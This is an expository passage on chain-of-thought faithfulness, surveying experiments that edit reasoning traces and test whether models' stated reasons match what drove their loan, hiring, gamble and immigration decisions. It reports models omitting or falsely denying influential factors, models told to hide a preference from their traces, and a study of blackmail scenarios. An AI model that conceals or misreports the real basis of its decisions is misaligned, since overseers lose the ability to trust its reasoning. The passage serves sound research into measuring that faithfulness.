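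Most earlier studies of bias tested factors chosen in advance, such as race and sex. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read 30 cases from each task and propose factors that might influence a decision. A second model wrote two versions of each case, one with more of the factor and one with less. Another model checked whether the versions differed in anything else that mattered, and this check removed 42% of the proposed factors. The procedure also dropped any factor that the model under test cited in more than 30% of its ordinary responses. It then compared that model's decisions on growing batches of pairs, and stopped early when the evidence was strong or a significant result had become very unlikely.

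For the comparison they used McNemar's test, which ignores every pair in which both versions receive the same decision. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the first version and *c* the number in which it accepts only the second. If the factor has no effect, chance should produce about as many flips in one direction as in the other. A common form of the test statistic is

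(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

Suppose that 1,000 pairs of loan applications differ only in the applicant's religion. The model approves only the minority-religion version in 60 pairs and only the majority-religion version in 23. The statistic is 37² / 83 = 16.5, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about once in 20,000 tries. If the counts were 100 and 63, the difference would still be 37, but the statistic would fall to 8.4, and chance would produce a value at least that large about once in 270 tries, or 0.37% of the time. A procedure that tests many factors will find some strong-looking differences by luck, so Arcuschin and colleagues divided the usual 5% threshold by the number of factors tested. This gave each factor a threshold between 0.03% and 0.16%, which the second result would not meet.

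### The loan example

Their main example comes from Claude Sonnet 4. The two versions of a loan application differed in one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. In the test, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, which would come to about 92 decisions over all 2,500 applications in the dataset. The model cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed between versions.

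In the pair they print, the model rejected one version and approved the other, although the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was the same in both. Both traces discussed the ratio, but it was an insurmountable problem in the rejection and was outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval.

Another pair from the same model concerns a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described the janitor as Caucasian, the trace called the income suspiciously high for the job, raised the possibility of fraud and ended in rejection. When it described the janitor as African American, the trace called the income strong and ended in approval. Other models reacted in similar ways to other details:

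| Model and task | Version the model preferred | Shift in acceptance (percentage points) | How often cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Formal writing | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Female applicant | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| QwQ-32B, hiring | Fluency in Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
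| Gemma 3 12B, loans | Flawless English | 3.5 | 1.0% |

A single pair proves little, even if its traces are striking, because each version received only one randomly sampled response. The evidence that religion had an effect is that, across many pairs, the decision flipped more often in one direction than the other.

Random flips also affect the mention rate. In the invented example with 60 and 23 flips, suppose chance produced 23 in each direction. Religion would then account for only 37 of the 83. A model that cited religion whenever it changed the decision, and only then, would cite it in 45% of the flipped pairs. The 30% threshold is therefore closer to the rate for full disclosure than it looks, and 12.4% is weaker evidence of omission than it would be if religion had caused every flip. Random flips are a much less plausible explanation for rates of 1% or 2%, like those for ethnicity,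 formal writing and flawless English.

### How much an omission shows

A trace can omit a cause without stating a false one. The debt ratio was in the application, and the model may well have weighed it in both runs. Religion could have made the model judge the ratio more harshly and therefore reject the application. In that case the trace reports a real step in the decision but omits religion's influence on it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

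That defence has limits in the loan example. A reader who is told that the ratio was an insurmountable problem will expect the model to reject other applicants with the same ratio and otherwise similar finances, but it approved the matching application. Whether religion or a random draw caused the flip, the rejection trace overstates how decisive the ratio was. For a researcher who wants to know what would change a simulated decision, that is a more serious fault than leaving out some causes.

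*Biases in the Blind Spot* counts a factor as cited even when the model mentions it only to dismiss it, so the procedure can miss some false statements. Grok 4.1 Fast often inferred an applicant's race from a name and wrote about it openly. In admissions it treated minority background as an advantage, but in loan cases it sometimes noted demographic details and called them irrelevant to the finances. If such a detail did affect the decision, the trace would contain a false denial, which is worse than not mentioning the factor. The procedure would still remove that factor from the list of unverbalized biases.

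The effects were also small. Across the seven models and three tasks, Arcuschin and colleagues found 52 unverbalized biases, with an average shift of 3.4 percentage points and a maximum of 6.0. About a third had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, although all passed the stricter paired test. So the omitted factor probably didn't decide the outcome in most individual cases. Small shifts still matter to a researcher who compares groups, since a four-point difference between simulated men and women could be the study's main result.

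Most of the factors that affected decisions appeared in the traces. On the loan task, 99 factors had significant effects on QwQ-32B, and the procedure removed 96 of them because the model cited them. Models often cited factors with large effects. In one hiring test, moving a candidate's address to the employer's city raised acceptance by 20 points, and the model cited location in every flipped pair. In another, better English raised acceptance by 21.5 points and appeared as a reason in 79% of responses, whereas in loan decisions it had a much smaller effect and almost never appeared. The search kept only factors that models seldom cited, so its 52 results are examples of what traces leave out and aren't representative of traces in general.

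Training a model to reason made little difference here. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has the same base model but lacks that training. The procedure removed 97.0% of influential factors for the first model and 97.2% for the second because the model had cited them, and each model had three unverbalized biases. Chua and Evans found a much larger gap, 59% to 7%, for artificial cues. A reasoning model may learn to comment on a planted hint because it stands out from the question. The influence of an applicant's name or writing style may be harder for the model to identify, since these are part of the case itself.

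All these figures depend on a language model that judged the traces. On 100 examples, the judge used in the main experiments agreed with the consensus of two human readers 84% of the time. The main difficulty was telling a passing mention from a reason. The judge more often counted a reason where the readers saw none than the reverse, so the procedure probably missed some unverbalized biases rather than reporting false ones. In a separate check, the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to follow a secret preference and keep it out of the trace. The procedure detected 34 of the 40 preferences. When the researchers told the model to state its preference openly, the procedure correctly excluded all 40. It can find only factors that a model or a person proposes, so finding none doesn't mean that the trace is complete.

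### Attributes of a persona

A lender wants to find attributes that influence a decision when they should not, but a researcher running a simulation puts age, income and sex into the persona so that they will influence the choice. If the trace omits an attribute that affected the choice, the explanation is therefore incomplete, but the omission does not make the simulated decision faulty.

People's explanations also leave out causes. A woman who refuses a gamble may say that she can't afford to lose. She probably wouldn't give her sex as a reason, even if women in the study take fewer gambles than men. Her sex may have contributed to her caution without being one of her reasons. In the post on the first hint study, Turpin notes that human explanations often omit important causes and that models learn from such explanations. A simulated woman's trace might therefore resemble real women's reasons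 because it leaves out her sex. The researcher still can't conclude from the trace that sex had no effect, or that its whole effect came through worry about losing money.

Paired personas can help with the second point if the researcher compares the reasons as well as the choices. Suppose the female bus driver takes the sure $27 more often. If her traces also mention bills and savings more often, part of the effect may pass through the written reasons; otherwise, it probably bypasses them. The researcher can also compare how the traces describe the same fact, such as the janitor's income, for different personas. If $40,000 is "tight" for one persona and "comfortable" for another with the same expenses, income alone can't explain why their choices differ.

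The loan and hiring results are also a reason to distrust some differences between personas. Every unverbalized gender bias that Arcuschin and colleagues found favoured women, and every racial or ethnic one favoured minorities. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they have no direct evidence for this. The models in these tests judged other people rather than speaking as them, so the same bias may not appear when a model plays a woman or a member of a minority. If training did bias a simulation in this way, the difference between groups would reflect the developer's choices more than human behaviour, and a plausible trace would not reveal the bias.

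One of the paper's smaller tests did use personas. Arcuschin and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, to answer political questions as a Democrat, a Republican, or a more radical version of either, and compared its answers with those it gave without a persona. Its reasoning mentioned the assigned identity in 67% of cases for the Democrat, 18% for the Republican, 89% for the radical Democrat and 48% for the radical Republican. Only the radical Republican persona changed the rate of agreement significantly, by 32 percentage points. When the researchers told the model to hide its assigned identity, it stopped mentioning it in all four conditions. The shifts in agreement became somewhat larger, and those for the ordinary Democrat and Republican also became significant.

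The wording of a persona prompt can therefore keep an attribute out of the trace even when the attribute still influences the decision. Simulation prompts often ask a model to stay in character or sound natural. These instructions are much milder than an order to conceal an identity, but they could still discourage the model from mentioning its profile. A low mention rate would then be partly due to the researcher's instructions.

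Changing only one attribute at a time is also difficult. The quality check in the hiring study rejected every attempt to vary a candidate's age, because the altered resumes also changed the amount and level of experience. Personas have the same problem. If the 45-year-old bus driver with two children becomes 22, the model may also assume younger children, lower pay or more years to recover a loss, and any of these assumptions may affect its choice. Comparing the two prompts can show that changing the age changed the choice, but not why. Measuring how much each attribute counts requires varying several of them independently and estimating their weights.

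## Experiments that edit the written reasoning and watch the decision

Changing the prompt can show that a persona's sex or the order of the options affects a choice, but not how much the written reasons contribute to it. To test that, a researcher keeps the prompt fixed, edits the written reasoning and lets the model decide again. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) state in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that if a model depends on a step, changing that step should change the answer in a predictable way. If the answer stays the same after most such changes, the written reasoning is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

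### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four kinds of edit on the written reasoning of a chat model with 175 billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight tests, ranging from school science to algebra, and wrote 100 reasoning traces for each question, with an average length of four sentences.

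The simplest edit is to cut the trace short and have the model answer immediately. The first sentence of the bus driver's trace gives the gamble's average value as $31.70, more than the sure $27, and the rest is about tight money and risk. If the trace is cut after that first sentence, what remains favours the gamble. If the model still takes the $27, it didn't need the sentences about money and risk, but if it now gambles, they mattered. When Lanham and colleagues removed the whole trace, the answer changed more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% on three sets of science questions.

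How much the model relied on its traces had little to do with how much they helped. On a test of logical reasoning, writing a trace raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet cutting the trace short changed more answers than on any other test except algebra. A trace can therefore change a decision without improving it, which matters for simulated choices because they have no correct answer.

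In a second kind of edit, researchers insert an error into one sentence of the reasoning and let the model write the rest. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. Another model changed the 24% to 20% in the trace. The chat model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. Averaged over the error's possible positions, this edit changed about half of the answers in algebra and about 7% on the easiest science test. In the bus driver's trace, a researcher could change the written average from $31.70 to $26.70. If the choice stays the same, that average probably played no part in it.

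Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording carries information that a reader would miss, like the private codes that Levy and colleagues describe. Lanham and colleagues had a model that couldn't see the question reword the beginning of each trace. Accuracy hardly changed, so they found no sign of such a code. They also replaced traces with rows of dots to test whether extra tokens help regardless of their meaning, and found no improvement. That result may not hold for current models, since ryan_greenblatt found that recent ones do better at mathematics when the prompt repeats the problem.

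Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight tests, writing a trace changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, models relied less on the trace when they were larger and when the sums were easier. Both conditions apply when a large current model makes a simple choice.

### How much of an effect passes through the trace

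The remaining edit replaces the model's reasoning trace with one it wrote for a different prompt. This lets researchers divide a persona's effect on the decision into a part that passes through the written reasons and a part that bypasses them, which statisticians call mediation analysis.

Suppose that a model takes a gamble 30% of the time with a cautious persona and 70% of the time with a bold one. The researcher collects many traces for each persona and tries all four combinations:

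| Persona in the prompt | Takes the gamble after a cautious persona's trace | Takes the gamble after a bold persona's trace |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30% | 45% |
| Bold | 55% | 70% |

*Y*(*x*, *r*) is the share of gambles with persona *x* and traces written for persona *r*. The *total effect* of changing the persona from cautious to bold is *Y*(bold, bold) − *Y*(cautious, cautious) = 70 − 30 = 40 percentage points. The *direct effect* of changing the persona but keeping the cautious traces is *Y*(bold, cautious) − *Y*(cautious, cautious) = 55 − 30 = 25 points. The *indirect effect* of changing only the traces is *Y*(cautious, bold) − *Y*(cautious, cautious) = 45 − 30 = 15 points.

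So 15 points of the difference come through the trace, and the other 25 come directly from the prompt, which also enters the formula for the decision. A researcher who attributed the whole difference to the bold persona's stated love of risk would be overstating its effect, which is less than half of the total.

These experiments have two practical problems. Many traces end with the choice itself, such as "so I choose B", and the model may simply copy it. The researcher has to remove such sentences, or the indirect effect will mostly measure copying. A swapped trace can also contradict the prompt. If the prompt describes a driver with little in savings and the trace describes comfortable savings, the model has to follow one or the other, a conflict that never arises in an ordinary run.

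The two parts don't always add up to the total. If the bold traces had raised the cautious persona's gambling only to 35%, the indirect effect would be 5 points, and another 10 would appear only when persona and trace were both bold. In that case, a trace's influence depends on the prompt that accompanies it. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) found a similar difference in a model that reads an instruction, writes out its reasoning and then moves a robot. When the instruction named the wrong object, supplying correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate, but when the instruction was right, putting the same error into the reasoning lowered the success rate by only 20.8 points.

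Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied mediation analysis to chain-of-thought in twelve models. In one example, they took the question of whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, replaced Vulcan with Neptune, and gave the model the reasoning for the Neptune version with the original question. They measured each effect as a loss of accuracy on the original question. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when it received altered reasoning.

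The results varied widely between tasks. On mathematical word problems, swapping the trace lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 56 points and GPT-4's by 21. On yes-or-no questions like the one about Poseidon, it lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 15 points and GPT-4's by 40. A model's reliance on its trace therefore depends on the task, so a researcher can't assume that a measurement from one task will hold in a new simulation.

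Paul and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback, which turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, may weaken the link between trace and answer. On the word problems, a small LLaMA-2 model had an indirect effect of 27.5 points and a direct effect of 8.5, while its chat version had an indirect effect of 1.4 and a direct effect of 36.7. But ChatGPT had similar training, and its answers depended heavily on the trace in the same test, so training on human feedback can't be the whole explanation.

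### Planting a thought

One might expect reasoning models to follow their traces more closely. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight reasoning models by writing a thought into the trace and letting the model continue. They chose 50 requests for five-item lists in which one item almost always appears. A list of the greatest scientists of the 20th century, for example, nearly always includes Einstein. The inserted thought was an instruction to leave that item out, with a reason. In the "extreme" version, the reason was hatred of humans. In the "plausible" version for Einstein, it was that pseudoscientific groups have misused his name. Each model answered each request 100 times under each condition.

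Afterwards, Hao and colleagues asked the model why it had left the item out. A judge model counted an answer as an acknowledgment if it gave the planted reason as the model's own.

| Model | Item included, no planted thought | Item included, extreme thought | Item included, plausible thought | Acknowledged extreme thought | Acknowledged plausible thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
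| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The thoughts planted in the reasoning clearly influenced the lists, but the later explanations usually gave other reasons, such as a wish to include diverse fields. Hao and colleagues seem to have asked the follow-up question after every run with a planted thought, including runs in which the model had kept the item and had nothing to acknowledge. Among the DeepSeek-R1 runs that omitted the item, the acknowledgment rate could therefore be as high as 63% for plausible thoughts, but only about 7% for extreme ones.

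Qwen3-235B could evidently draw on the planted reason, because it gave the plausible one in most of its answers. It gave the extreme one much less often, which suggests that its explanations depend on how acceptable the reason sounds. This is a problem for simulation studies that interview agents after they have chosen. An agent whose trace contains an unattractive motive, such as spite towards the other player in a trust game, may give a more respectable one in the interview, in which case the trace would be the better record.

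### Text written after the answer is settled

The planted thoughts came before the model had made up its list, but much of an ordinary trace may come too late to have such an influence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for when a model settles on its answer. They gave nine open-weight models questions from seven reasoning tests. After each step, they estimated from the activations whether the model already favoured the correct answer, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the trace yet. The estimate and the trace agreed at only 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches, 58.0% came at steps where the estimate had stopped changing but the written deliberation continued.

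Li and colleagues then edited the traces to test whether this late text affected the answer. Replacing it with unrelated text lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, whereas replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps lowered it more. In another test, cutting the trace at one of the late steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. This is weaker evidence that much of the late text had no effect, because a random cut will often fall before the model has found the answer and so should do worse even if the late steps are useful.

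The agreement rate depended heavily on the task. It was 91% for one model on simple logic problems and 4% for another on a planning test. The rate concerns only when the choice was settled, and reasons written after that point can still be the real ones. Simulated choices have no correct answer, so a researcher using the method on them would have to track the option the model eventually picks.

Readers can't easily tell which steps matter. Du and colleagues measured each step's importance by having the model write new endings, then tested whether language models could judge that importance from the text. In the traces of a small Qwen3 model, only 1.8% of steps changed the chance of reaching the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. The best judge without special training reached only a ninth of the highest score that measurement noise would allow. Judges trained for the task reached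 about half of that ceiling on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10–20% on traces that ended in a right one. People might do better, but many studies now use language models to sort and count the reasons in traces. Such a count shows which reasons are common but is little evidence of which ones moved the decision.

A step that scores low on this measurement can still matter. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that the model always evaluates correctly. Each intermediate result is necessary, but adding it doesn't change the expected outcome because the model would have written it anyway. "Money is tight" would also score low if nearly every trace for the bus driver contained it. Replacing the phrase with "money is no problem" might still reverse the choice, which would show that the decision depends on what the step says, a dependence that resampling would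 not reveal.

Du and colleagues also tested a task closer to a simulated choice. A small reasoning model judged 100 personal stories in which most readers had found the author in the wrong. When the prompt suggested that the author was not in the wrong, the model gave that verdict 95% of the time, compared with 37% without the suggestion. The share of traces containing at least one step that mattered to the verdict fell from 58% to 15%. The suggestion had mostly fixed the verdict before the reasoning began. A forcefully worded persona could have the same effect on a simulated participant, so that the written reasoning has little influence on the choice.

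### Why rewarding good answers isn't enough

Reinforcement learning might seem to solve this problem, since a model that earns rewards for answers it reaches by reasoning should learn to use its reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 kinds of puzzle. They trained small models, mainly one with 3 billion parameters, and rewarded only the final answer. To measure the trace's influence, they cut it after each of its *T* tokens and recorded the probability *p*ₖ that the model would give its final answer after the first *k* tokens. Their score is

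(1/*T*) Σₖ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The score is zero if the answer is equally likely wherever the cut falls. It is high if the answer becomes likely only near the end of the trace.

Training lowered this score on 19 of the 40 tasks, and 18 tasks ended with a score below 0.1. Yu and colleagues also removed any statement of the answer from the traces and tested whether another model could work out the answer from what remained, without seeing the question. Training made this harder on 17 tasks. On one matrix puzzle, accuracy rose while the traces shrank to vague plans that skipped the steps.

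A reward for the final answer is the same whether the answer depends on the trace or the model could have given it immediately. To test whether this explained the result, Yu and colleagues trained separate models to answer without reasoning. On the tasks where both scores had ended low, these models did about as well as the ones that wrote traces, and slightly better on average. On the other tasks, where the trace kept its influence, training with reasoning gave accuracy 18 points higher than training without it.

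The reward that Zhu and colleagues used for predicting human choices has the same gap, because a model could learn to earn it while making little use of its written reasons. Swapping reasoning traces between gambles can test whether their model learned to do this.

Yu and colleagues found two ways to make traces more influential. On eight tasks where the traces had little influence, they first trained the model on 64 worked traces from a stronger model. The influence score then rose to about 0.4 during reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 without the worked traces. Adding the score to the reward also made traces more influential, without reducing accuracy. But this reward only makes the answer depend on the text, whether or not the reasons in the text are the ones that favoured the answer. For a preference between a sure sum and a gamble, no outside standard could identify the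 right reasons.

### Edits that a model ignores or repairs

If a decision stays the same after an edit, the trace may not have mattered, or the edit may have failed. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared ways of editing traces in scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand, or taken from another model or context, had almost no effect. The model often ignored them or soon wrote something that overrode them. The effects were much larger when the model rewrote the passage itself, and for some kinds of sentence the blackmail or reporting stopped entirely. A researcher who tried only handwritten edits would have wrongly concluded that the traces didn't matter.

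Sentences about self-preservation had little influence on the model's behaviour under any of the methods, even though a reader looking for the motive behind the blackmail would probably have picked them out.

A related problem is that the model may repair the edited reasoning. GPT-4's low indirect effect on word problems arose partly because it treated the swapped steps as mistakes and wrote correct ones after them. This doesn't show that GPT-4 ignores its trace, since correcting the steps required processing them. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies such recoveries by having a reasoning model continue a natural-sounding trace, written by GPT-5, that stops right after an arithmetic error. Repair is easiest when the prompt contains the information needed to detect the error. A model can use the prizes and odds in the prompt to correct a false expected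 value for the gamble, but a changed preference is harder to correct unless the persona rules it out.

A small edit may also leave the rest of the trace supporting the original decision. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent had to decide whether to move a file, and its reasoning included notes that the file was locked. The experimenters reversed those notes after the agent had written its plan. In one model, this raised the log-probability of the command to move the file by 4.2, making the command about 67 times as likely. The increase was 28% of the effect of swapping the whole trace, and the agent still never moved the file. A study that recorded only the final action would have found no influence. For a simulated choice, it is therefore better to measure the probability of each option, or estimate it from many runs, than to check whether one answer flips.

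Truncation avoids some of these problems because, as *LIFT* (2025) points out, it adds no unnatural sentence that could disturb what follows. But it removes everything after the cut, so it can't separate the influence of one reason from that of the next.

### Influence without the stated reason

Suppose that deleting "I am risk-averse" from the bus driver's trace makes the model take the gamble much more often. The sentence clearly influenced the choice, but an unstated factor, such as the persona's sex, may have led the model to write it. If so, the trace is causally important by the edit test but omits the factor that produced it. Lanham and colleagues accept that their tests can't establish faithfulness without independent knowledge of how the model reached its answer.

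The part of the written reasoning that influences the decision may also not be the stated reason. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, both kinds of planted thought contained an instruction to avoid the item, followed by a justification. Qwen3-235B still listed the item 8.1% of the time when the justification was extreme (hatred of humans) and 7.1% of the time when it was plausible (a worry about pseudoscience). Most likely, the model followed the instruction and the justification hardly mattered. DeepSeek-R1 omitted the item more often for the extreme reason than for the plausible one, but the extreme thoughts also used capital letters and repeated the instruction, so the reason may not explain that difference either.

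A researcher can separate the effect of a trace's reason from the effect of its conclusion by changing only the reason. If "I would rather have the sure sum because money is tight" and "I would rather have the sure sum because I like the number 27" lead the model to choose the $27 equally often, then the model is following the stated preference, and the reason given for it has no measurable effect on the choice.

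## Tests on decisions whose basis is known

A researcher needs an independent account of what a decision depended on to judge whether the stated reason is correct, and most simulated choices come without one. Researchers can get one by having a model make hundreds of similar choices and calculating how much each feature of the options affected them. They can also train a model to choose according to feature weights they picked, or give it an explicit rule and check whether its decisions follow it.

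### Estimating weights from choices

Suppose a simulated commuter chooses between a slow train and a faster one that costs more. Here the utility of each option depends on both its price and its travel time:

*U* = −0.10 × (price in euros) − 0.05 × (time in minutes) + *ε*

The numbers −0.10 and −0.05 are *attribute weights*. Each measures how strongly one feature of an option moves the choice. The term *ε* is random and covers everything the researcher doesn't observe, so the same commuter can choose differently on different days. Under the usual assumption about how *ε* varies, the probability of taking the fast train is

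*P*(fast) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)),

where Δ is the fast train's utility minus the slow train's, leaving out the random terms. This is the logit model. If the fast train saves ten minutes and costs two euros extra, the time saved adds 0.5 and the price subtracts 0.2. Δ is then 0.3, and the commuter takes the fast train 57% of the time.

A researcher sees only the choices and has to infer the weights from them. Solving the formula for Δ gives Δ = ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)], so a share of 57% means that Δ is about 0.3. Many pairs of weights would produce that value, so the researcher needs a second offer. If the fast train still saves ten minutes but costs eight euros extra, the commuter takes it 43% of the time, and Δ is about −0.3. The six additional euros lowered Δ by 0.6, or 0.10 per euro. The two euros in the first offer therefore lowered Δ by 0.2, so the ten minutes saved must have raised it by 0.5,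 or 0.05 per minute.

Real studies estimate many weights at once by finding the set that makes the observed choices most probable. They vary the attributes independently, because if price and speed always rose together, nobody could tell which one the commuter was responding to. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) describes this design as one of the most widely used ways of measuring preferences.

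Suppose the commuter takes the fast train and the trace reads "I decided mainly on cost." That misreports the weights, because cost counted against the fast train and had less than half the effect of time. Comparing the two weights directly would hide the error, since the cost weight (0.10 per euro) is a larger number than the time weight (0.05 per minute), but they are in different units. Each factor's effect is its weight multiplied by the difference between the options. If the fast train saved only two minutes and cost five euros extra, time would add 0.1 and cost would subtract 0.5, so "mainly cost" would be a good account of a decision to take the slow train.

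Weights also reflect how consistent the choices are. A commuter with weights of −0.20 and −0.10 takes the fast train in the original offer 65% of the time, but still values a minute at 50 cents. Researchers comparing two models should therefore compare the ratios between weights, not the raw numbers.

Estimated weights summarize behaviour but don't reveal the steps that produced it. A commuter who pays for the fast train whenever it costs less than about five euros per ten minutes saved, with an occasional lapse, would make much the same choices as one who weighs every euro and minute. A trace that described this cutoff could be faithful without mentioning weights. The weights can show that a trace names the wrong attribute, but they usually can't show which of two calculations the model performed.

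### Weights instilled by training

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) assigned the weights that determined each choice. They created 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. Each attribute received a random weight between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, training the finished models further on 50 choices by each character. The examples included the options and the choice, but not the weights.

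Each model then made 5,000 new choices, from which Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights it had learned. These correlated with the intended weights at .84 and .87. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without making a choice or seeing their earlier ones. The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not been trained on the characters' choices, the correlations were .10 and −.01. General knowledge of what people like in a condo therefore can't explain the trained models' accuracy.

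A correlation of .54 is compatible with quite crude reports. A model could report only whether a character liked or disliked each attribute, and give every attribute the same strength. If the true weights were spread evenly between −100 and +100, such reports would correlate about .87 with them if the direction was always right, and about .54 if it was right 81% of the time. The result therefore shows that the reports contained some information about the models' weights, but not necessarily about how large the weights were. For the commuter, direction alone would be of little use, since everyone prefers cheaper and faster trains and a researcher wants to know how many euros a minute is worth.

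Training the models on accurate reports for half of the characters improved their reports for the other half, which then correlated at .74 and .75 with the weights the models used. Reports also improved for 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had instilled, with the correlation rising from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues say the highest correlation observed in people is about .80. The new characters are closer to an ordinary simulated participant but are a weaker test of self-knowledge. If a model relies on common sense both to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean and to describe his tastes, the choice and the description will agree even if the model has no access to how it chose.

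These experiments test what models report on request, not what they write in traces. The researchers asked for a number for each of five named attributes, so the model couldn't leave one out. A trace doesn't have to cover every factor, and in the hint experiments, models often omitted one that had changed their answer. Plunkett and colleagues also distinguish what models can report from what they report unprompted. They leave open whether the models introspect. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's tastes without inspecting the decision itself.

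In a second training study, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of individual decisions. They gave the small model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed. They trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, what the new answer would be. Its predictions were fully correct in 83% of test cases, compared with 9% for an untrained copy and 58% for a different model of similar size that had the same training. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has some privileged access to its own workings. The untrained copy predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had built the set so that about half of the answers changed. Here too the researchers asked directly about the factor they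 had in mind, and the answer came from a trained copy, whereas a simulated participant that uses a model as the developer released it has not been asked that question or given that training.

### Stated principles and actual choices

In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) compared the choices and explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without training the models to make the two match. They told the models to act as a US immigration officer and choose one applicant from each of 10,000 random pairs. The profiles varied in nine attributes, including gender, country of origin, education and job plans. The models answered with one word. In separate interviews, the researchers asked them to rank the attributes and explain their preferences.

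In an interview, GPT-3.5 wrote that "gender should not influence immigration decisions". In the choice experiment, its weight for a male applicant was −0.34, meaning it would pick a man over an otherwise identical woman 42% of the time. GPT-4's weight was −0.52, which corresponds to 37%. The interview statement is a principle rather than a report of what the model did, so it isn't strictly false. But a researcher who took it as the answer to whether gender mattered would have missed GPT-3.5's 16-percentage-point preference for women.

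Besides concealing a bias, an explanation can suggest one that the choices don't show, as GPT-4's remarks about countries did. In interviews, both models rated Germany and France highly and Poland lower, and GPT-4 wrote that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need additional security checks. Mao and Zhao treat these remarks as evidence of bias. In GPT-4's choices, however, the weights relative to an applicant from India were 0.34 for Poland, 0.36 for Iraq and 0.31 for Sudan, against 0.28 for Germany and −0.07 for France. These estimates are too uncertain to rank Iraq above Germany, but there is no sign that GPT-4 marked Iraqi or Polish applicants down.

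The models' explanations were more accurate on larger factors. Mao and Zhao report both the choices and the reasons for one pair of applicants in the interviews. The first was a gardener from China who used an interpreter and had once visited on a tourist visa. The second was a child care provider from the Philippines who spoke fluent English and had once entered without authorization. The table applies the estimated weights to this pair, with positive numbers favouring the gardener.

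| Difference between the applicants | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Eighth-grade education, against none | +1.04 | +0.95 |
| Interpreter, against fluent English | −2.01 | −1.96 |
| China, against the Philippines | +0.02 | −0.20 |
| Gardener, against child care provider | −0.80 | −0.57 |
| Three to five years of experience, against more than five | −0.50 | −0.28 |
| Tourist visit, against unauthorized entry | +1.19 | +3.94 |
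| Total | −1.06 | +1.88 |

By these weights, GPT-3.5 should choose the gardener about 26% of the time and GPT-4 about 87%. In the interviews, GPT-3.5 chose the child care provider and cited language, profession and experience. GPT-4 chose the gardener and wrote that the main reason was the earlier legal entry. Both explanations fit the weights, but GPT-4's is more impressive because it identified the decisive factor and did not emphasise education. GPT-3.5 listed everything that favoured the applicant it chose, which any reader of the two profiles could have done.

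One pair is weak evidence, and the models are old. Mao and Zhao used a GPT-3.5 from November 2023 and a GPT-4 from April 2024, neither of which is a reasoning model. They collected 10,000 choices from each model but took the explanations from a few conversations, and other conversations might have produced different opinions about Poland.

### Naming the most important attribute

Freedman and Toni (2026) ran a larger test on newer models in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They gave four models choices between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model named its choice and then the most important attribute, as in "A. Safety." Freedman and Toni estimated the attributes' weights from choices on 400 problems and used them to predict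 the choices on 100 others. They treated the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice as its main driver.

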